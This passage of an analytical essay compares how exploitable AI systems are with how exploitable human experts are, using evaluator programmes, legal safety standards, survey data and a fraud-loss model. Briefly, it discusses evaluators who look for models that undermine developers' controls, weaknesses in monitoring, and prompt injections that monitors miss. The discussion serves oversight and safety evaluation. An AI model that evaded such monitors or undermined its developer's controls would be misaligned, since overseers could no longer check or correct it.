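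OpenAI says that most attacks it knows of fail because the model refuses, and that Safe Url handles the rare remaining cases. It gives no failure rate for either layer, so outsiders can't work out the chain above for its system. Asking for confirmation also makes the user the last check, and the user may click without reading, as many of the hospital employees did.

Banks and shops long ago developed checks on individual actions by human staff, and an operator can apply many of them to an AI agent from the first day. It is harder to find an AI equivalent of the licensing board or outside inspector, who examines whether the whole arrangement works well.

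### Inspectors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluation of AI companies changed quickly in 2026. In June, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions.

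Five days later METR published a critical review of Anthropic's August risk report, though the work predated the new access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They thought Anthropic was probably right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause it. They were less impressed by the safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" (a model pursuing aims its developer doesn't want). They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

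Anthropic could have vetoed this review but made no redactions. METR had wider access for its next assessment. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published the same day, reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers can't check much of the reasoning.

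OpenAI followed on November 16 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced assessments with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six Apollo Research staff will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's controls, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* reports that Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests.

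Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes some of Apollo's terms. OpenAI can ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) likewise describes the pilot as much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

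Gyges (2026) had already argued in September, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, that METR could not be an effective check on the company. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and Gyges points out that similar ties could disqualify an accountant from an audit. Gyges also thinks METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR publicly criticized Anthropic in its October and November reviews, which is some evidence against the concern about ties. The reviews don't resolve the concern about authority, because METR can only report what it finds, while a medical board can stop a doctor from practising.

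That can still lead to corrections. METR reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, then updated its review in May and said it expected the company to revise the public version accordingly.

Most of this work is about whether a model will misbehave without being tricked, so it only partly covers exploitability. It is relevant here mainly because the evaluators examine more than the model. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. For example, a company's monitors may not cover every place where the model is running, and they would miss a successful prompt injection in any place they don't cover.

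### Deference, volume and blame

A human reviewer adds little if they assume that the model is usually right. If the reviewer in the chain above misses 80% of the model's mistakes instead of 20%, the share of attacks that get through rises from 1.8% to 7.2%. Reviewers are tempted to defer when the model performs well on ordinary cases, because they then spend weeks agreeing with it before the first attack.

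One remedy is to have reviewers decide before they see the model's answer, as the second radiologist decided before seeing the first one's. In a study called ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results, and any scan that the AI rated above a set risk went to a joint discussion even if neither radiologist had picked it out. *AI software as a third reader* reports that the two radiologists and the AI together did better than the usual two radiologists. But this arrangement saves hardly any work, and saving work is often why an organization wanted AI.

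Staff shortages already limit checking in some places that use only human readers. European guidelines recommend double reading, but *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* notes that several countries struggle to sustain it because they have too few experienced breast radiologists. With AI, the volumes can be much larger. If reviewing a claim takes as long as handling it, the insurer in the earlier example would need 10,000 reviewers, as many people as it needed to handle the claims without AI.

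Reviewing a sample takes far fewer people and still works well against a reused exploit. At that insurer, 540 false claims got past the AI system each hour. If 100 people review a random 1% of all claims and recognize four in five of the false ones they see, they will catch about four false claims an hour on average, with only about a 1% chance of catching none in the first hour. The reviewers stop almost none of the false claims, but they discover the trick quickly, and the operator can then block it. Sampling would help much less if the attacker needed to succeed only once, or if the false claims also looked genuine to people.

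It is also less clear who should pay when an AI system is fooled than when a person is. The Kentucky court could hold McDonald's responsible because the company knew about the calls and its own staff carried out the search. But a hidden instruction in an email might get a company's AI agent to leak a customer's records. The company chose the agent, a developer trained it, another firm may have connected it to the records, and the attacker may be abroad. Contracts can divide the cost among the firms, but the customer is not a party to them. Until courts or legislators settle such cases, each firm can hope that another will pay, which weakens its reason to pay for checks.

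### Expert against model, or organization against organization

A fair comparison of an AI system with the people it would replace covers the whole organization around each. Comparing an isolated model with a radiologist who has colleagues, a licence and an insurer favours the radiologist, because the result partly reflects the colleagues' help. A seller of AI systems makes the opposite mistake by crediting a product with reviews and spending limits that the customer hasn't set up.

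Breast screening already has a comparison of the right kind in MASAI, a large Swedish trial. It randomly assigned women to standard double reading or to a system in which AI sent higher-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that the AI-supported system found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, with 44% less reading work and no significant rise in false alarms. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a smaller difference in an earlier analysis of the first 80,033 women, 6.1 against 5.1, which narrowly missed statistical significance. The trial doesn't show whether the improvement came from the AI or the radiologists, but a health service can choose between the two systems without that information.

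The trial had no adversary, so it provides little evidence about exploitability. An insurer could run a similar test by paying people to submit false claims to two departments, one with human claims handlers and one where AI makes the first decision. The testers would need the same chance to practise on both. The departments should also have the same total budget, so that the second could use some of the wages it saves to pay reviewers. The insurer would compare how much money each department lost.

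Comparing one expert with one model still makes sense when no one else checks the answers of either. Someone who asks a chatbot about an investment late at night has no one to review the answer, and someone who asks a knowledgeable friend usually doesn't either. The comparison also helps an organization decide which step of a process to strengthen.

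## Human performance as a standard of tolerable risk

An organization that has fairly compared its staff with an AI system still has to decide how good the AI needs to be. If human performance is the standard, the AI only has to be about as hard to fool as the people it replaces. Safety law often bases similar thresholds on existing performance, but rarely on the average person's, and some rules demand more than people achieve.

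### At least as safe as before

Railway engineers in France use a principle called GAMAB, short for *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"). A new railway system must be at least as safe overall as a comparable existing one. Designers can therefore increase one risk if they reduce others enough to compensate. For example, new trains can have slightly riskier doors if they are much less likely to collide.

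The principle works only if the designers know how the new system can fail. Van Veen (2014) warns in *Is it safe enough?* that railways are introducing many new and complex techniques, and that the risk of accidents rises steeply with complexity. Someone who applied GAMAB to KataGo in 2021 would have approved it easily, because it had far better results than any professional and nobody had yet found the cyclic attack.

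Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the transport secretary to write principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". According to the Department for Transport's *Public perceptions of the safety of automated vehicles*, this is already the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely.

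The department published its draft principles in June 2026 in *Automated vehicles* (2026), which sets the standard at equal to careful and competent drivers and no higher. This is still above the average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Legal advisers to the government had earlier proposed three possible standards:

1. The vehicles match a careful, competent person at the wheel.
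2. They match someone who never causes an accident through their own fault.
3. They beat the average driver overall.

Everyone who responded to the advisers agreed that the vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but they disagreed about which standard to use. In a later round, some people called the "careful and competent" standard unambitious. The department says nobody has defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it. It also expects that requiring more than a draft United Nations regulation, which uses the same benchmark, would delay vehicles that could save lives.

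The department decided against a numerical target, such as requiring a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers have. Too few self-driving vehicles use British roads to provide the evidence, and collision figures are available only after the government has authorized a vehicle. The draft instead describes good driving, such as anticipating hazards and adapting to the weather.

It leaves out resistance to cyberattacks, which the department wants other rules to cover. Human drivers would be a poor benchmark for that resistance anyway, because accident records consist mostly of ordinary mistakes and include very few cases of someone deliberately tricking a driver into crashing. The records therefore provide almost no evidence of how exploitable drivers are.

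### What a reasonable person would have done

Negligence law also uses a human standard. People who injure someone by taking less care than a reasonable person would have taken usually have to pay for the harm. The reasonable person is not the average person. In *Nettleship v Weston* (1971), an English court held a learner to the standard of a competent, experienced driver, although most learners can't meet it.

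Common practice isn't always good enough either. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because their crews had no working radios and missed the weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held the owners responsible because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

This standard differs from a failure rate in two ways that matter for exploitability. First, a court looks at the particular mistake. An AI system might approve fewer fraudulent payments than a clerk, but some might be so absurd that any clerk would have refused them. The system would then do better on average but still make mistakes that would be negligent if a person made them. KataGo's failure to defend its ring is a mistake of this kind.

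Second, a reasonable person learns from what has already happened. A careful manager could perhaps believe a good hoax caller once. But in the McDonald's case, the court focused on the company's failure to warn its restaurants about calls it already knew about. The human standard can therefore excuse an AI system the first time a clever exploit works, but it probably doesn't excuse an operator who lets the same exploit work 5,000 times.

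### Rules that can demand more

British workplace safety law instead requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner killed by a collapsing tunnel wall, the court interpreted this as weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to reduce it. An employer can leave out a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

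Under this rule, matching human performance is not enough if a cheap precaution would make the system safer. The rule can also be more lenient than GAMAB, because a new system that is worse than the old one can still pass if improving it would cost far too much. Britain's workplace safety regulator therefore treats some risks as intolerable even when reducing them is expensive. The Scottish Law Commission also considered the "reasonably practicable" approach for self-driving vehicles.

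The European Union's AI Act doesn't use a human benchmark for robustness. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist attempts by outsiders to exploit the systems' weaknesses and change their behaviour. The article mentions inputs designed to make a model fail, which would include adversarial examples. A developer can't meet this requirement just by showing that people are easy to fool too, although human performance might help to decide what level is appropriate.

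These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for most high-risk uses and August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Even then, they won't cover every system an attacker might want to exploit. For example, the Act classifies most systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but exempts those that detect financial fraud.

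### Is a stricter standard for machines unfair?

Some philosophers think people already expect too much of machines. Their dispute is about transparency, but parts of it carry over to exploitability.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to proposals that would keep AI systems out of important decisions unless people can inspect their inner workings. Nobody can inspect a judge's brain either, and although judges give reasons, people are often wrong about what influenced them and make up a justification afterwards. Zerilli and colleagues think that an AI system should give the sort of explanation people give each other, such as which factors counted most, and that asking for more is usually a double standard.

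Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, sets the argument out in two premises. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and if that is true, it is a mistake to worry that they should be more transparent. The matching argument about exploitability would be:

1. AI systems are no more exploitable than human experts.
2. If so, it is a mistake to worry that they should be less exploitable.

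Whether an AI system is more exploitable than people depends on the system and the task. GPT-4 was easier than people to steer in a choice between two planets but harder to exploit in a trust game. Even when an AI system is no more exploitable than people, its exploitability isn't always acceptable. If clerks and an AI system each approve 5% of fraudulent payments, and a cheap software check would halve the AI's rate, the company should add the check, because the extra losses are worth preventing however the clerks perform.

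Zerilli and colleagues argue that standards should depend on what is at stake, not on who decides. They are replying to people who want stricter rules for algorithms because one algorithm can affect millions of people, and they point out that a supreme court can too. Their principle seems right, and it applies to exploitability, but it doesn't lead to equal treatment in practice. If an exploit works thousands of times on an AI system and only a few times on a clerk, more is at stake with the AI, so the principle requires more protection for the AI.

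Zerilli and colleagues' reply about accountability applies less well to exploitation. Courts and employers can punish people but not algorithms, which might seem to justify stricter rules for algorithms. Zerilli and colleagues respond that people need the threat of punishment because they have bad motives, which machines lack. This is reasonable if the worry is that a clerk might take bribes. But in exploitation the bad motive belongs to the attacker, and the threat of dismissal also makes honest clerks more careful. With an AI system, the developer or operator has to face that pressure instead.

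In 2022 the philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh gave two arguments for a double standard for humans and machines. The first starts from the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor on the Boeing 737 Max indicated that the plane's nose was too high, and an automatic system pushed the nose down. Saying that the system "believed" the nose was too high, as one might explain a person's action, leaves out a design fault, the system's reliance on a single sensor. Engineers can examine and change a machine's design far more easily than anyone can rewire a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that this control makes people more responsible for what machines do, and that people should therefore normally hold machines to a higher standard.

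This argument carries over well. Wu's explanation about counting empty points at least suggests what to change in KataGo, while saying that KataGo "thought" its ring was safe doesn't help anyone repair it. A developer can also attack a copy of a model millions of times before releasing it, which nobody can do to a new employee. But responsibility should depend on how much control the developer has. Tseng's team knew which attack it wanted to stop and still couldn't make a Go program robust to new versions of it. It seems fairer to hold operators to a high standard on things they can reliably control, such as payment limits and how quickly they stop an attack, than to expect a model that nobody can fool.

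The second argument is about networks that combine thousands of pixels or other inputs in ways that don't correspond to any human concept. Such a network might classify dogs correctly without using anything like the belief that dogs have four legs. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that no humanlike explanation of it would be faithful, so people have to examine its design. This argument matters much less for exploitability, because testers can measure how often an attack succeeds without understanding why, and the adversary that beat KataGo had no access to its weights.

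### How much safer people want machines to be

Even if equal treatment is fair, the public may not accept it. Most of the evidence comes from surveys about self-driving cars.

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, introduced an indirect way to measure how much safer people think self-driving cars should be. They surveyed 499 people in China. Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, later added 549 people in South Korea. Each participant judged whether various risks from either human-driven or self-driving cars were acceptable, such as one death a year for every 10,000 people. The researchers then compared the risk levels that the same share of each group accepted.

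Half of the Korean participants accepted a yearly risk of about 10 deaths per million people from human-driven cars, but only 2.2 per million from self-driving ones. Averaged over several such comparisons, participants wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human-driven ones in Korea and 4.7 times as safe in China. For accidents that only damaged property, they wanted self-driving cars to be about 3.5 times as safe in both countries.

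The actual risk on Korean roads was about 85 deaths per million, more than eight times what half the participants would accept from human drivers. People tolerate more danger than they call acceptable in a survey, so the ratio between the risks they accept from the two kinds of car is probably more informative than the figures themselves. In a follow-up experiment, Chinese students imagined riding with either a taxi driver or a self-driving car of average human safety. They were less willing to accept the risk from the self-driving car, mainly because they trusted it less, not because they found it more frightening.

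American passengers also want a large safety margin. Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. One reason is that people overrate their own driving. The median participant thought 66% of accidents would be avoided if everyone drove as they did, and those who rated themselves highest wanted the car to be safest. However, Shariff and colleagues cite an estimate that introducing self-driving cars once they are 10% safer would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect.

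Suraci's *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles* reports the results of a British survey of 1,000 people, which used the careful and competent driver as its benchmark.

| Safety compared with a careful and competent driver | Willing to use the vehicle |
| --- | --- |
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

The jump from 3.7% to 36.8% suggests that human performance is a good minimum, but most people want something better. How officials explain the benchmark also matters. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes workshops where 84 people discussed, among other things, what "careful and competent" means. The share who considered it a reasonable benchmark rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Participants accepted it once they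 understood that it was a higher standard than the average driver meets, though the organizers also called it a "golden standard", which may have helped.

These demands may be realistic. The British consultation cites research by Waymo, a self-driving car company, that found its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. By this measure, its cars are about 6.7 times as safe (1/0.15), a larger improvement than the Chinese and Korean participants wanted for deaths. The figure covers only one company's cars in American cities, so it is weak evidence about other companies or places.

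None of these results concern attackers. People might want an even larger margin for a machine that criminals are trying to fool, or they might not care much if the only harm is that a company loses money.

### Clerks against an AI system

A simplified case shows how much the choice of standard matters. A company receives 1,000 fraudulent payment requests a year, each for $10,000. Its clerks approve 5% of them, and an AI system would approve 2%. The company loses an average of $500,000 a year with the clerks and would lose $200,000 with the AI. By this count, it should switch to the AI.

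Now suppose there is also a 1% chance each year that someone finds an exploit in the AI and uses it for 5,000 extra payments before the company stops it. The AI's expected yearly loss is

$$\$10{,}000 \times (1{,}000f + qm)$$

where $f$ is the share of ordinary fraud it approves, $q$ is the yearly chance of an exploit and $m$ is the number of extra payments. With $f = 0.02$, $q = 0.01$ and $m = 5{,}000$, this comes to \$10,000 × (20 + 50) = \$700,000. The AI is now worse than the clerks, although it is still better at spotting ordinary fraud. If the company can stop the exploit after 3,000 payments, the expected loss falls to \$500,000 and the two are equal again.

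| What changes | Clerks' expected loss | AI's expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | $500,000 | $700,000 |
| The company stops the exploit after 3,000 payments | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Careful clerks approve only 1% of fraud | $100,000 | $700,000 |
| Overworked clerks approve 8% of fraud | $800,000 | $700,000 |
| Nobody looks for an exploit | $500,000 | $200,000 |
| The yearly chance of an exploit is 3% | $500,000 | $1,700,000 |

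The result can depend on which clerks the AI is compared with. It does better than the overworked clerks despite the exploit, but would do worse than the careful ones even if the exploit were fixed. If the company uses the British approach to driving, it should compare the AI with careful clerks, including the checks that normally surround them. But if it can't hire such people, its finances will depend on how the AI compares with the clerks it has.

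The attacker matters just as much, because the chance of an exploit depends partly on who wants to find one. Here an exploit is worth up to \$50 million to a fraudster, so a criminal gang might well raise the yearly chance well above 1%. If the same model checked invoices between a company's own departments, it might face no attackers.

The AI's expected yearly loss equals the clerks' when the yearly chance of an exploit is 0.6%, since 0.006 × 5,000 × \$10,000 = \$300,000. No company could learn from experience whether the real chance is above or below that. Even if the chance stayed constant, the company would need about 500 years without an exploit to be 95% confident that it was under 0.6%, because $0.994^{500}$ is about 5%. Limiting the number of payments is much easier than estimating this probability, so the company should probably put most of its effort into limiting payments.

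Average losses also don't show how much a bad year would differ between the clerks and the AI. If the clerks make mistakes independently, they will lose less than about \$700,000 in 99 years out of 100. Their mistakes are probably somewhat correlated, which would make bad years worse, but their losses would still be far below the \$50.2 million the AI would lose in a year with an exploit. The chance of at least one such year in a decade is $1 - 0.99^{10}$, or nearly 10%.

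Stopping the exploit after 3,000 payments makes the AI's expected loss equal to the clerks' but leaves a possible loss of \$30.2 million. A huge bank might accept that risk, but a loss that size would bankrupt a company with \$20 million in cash. If that company could survive losing at most \$5 million in a year, it would have to stop the exploit after 480 payments. The AI's expected loss would then be \$248,000, about half the clerks'.

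Some safety rules already treat rare disasters more strictly than frequent small accidents. European railway rules set design targets for how rarely technical equipment should fail. The target is a hundred times stricter for failures that could directly kill many people than for failures that would typically affect very few.

The standards described above would set different requirements for this company. Under GAMAB, applied to average losses, it could use the AI once it could stop an exploit after 3,000 payments. If monitoring that cut this to 500 payments were available for \$100,000 a year, it would save an average of \$250,000 a year. A duty to do whatever is reasonably practicable would therefore require the monitoring, even though the AI already matched the clerks. If the company's customers wanted the same 3.5-fold margin that people wanted for property damage on the roads, the AI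 could lose no more than about \$143,000 a year, a limit it would exceed even if nobody ever found an exploit.
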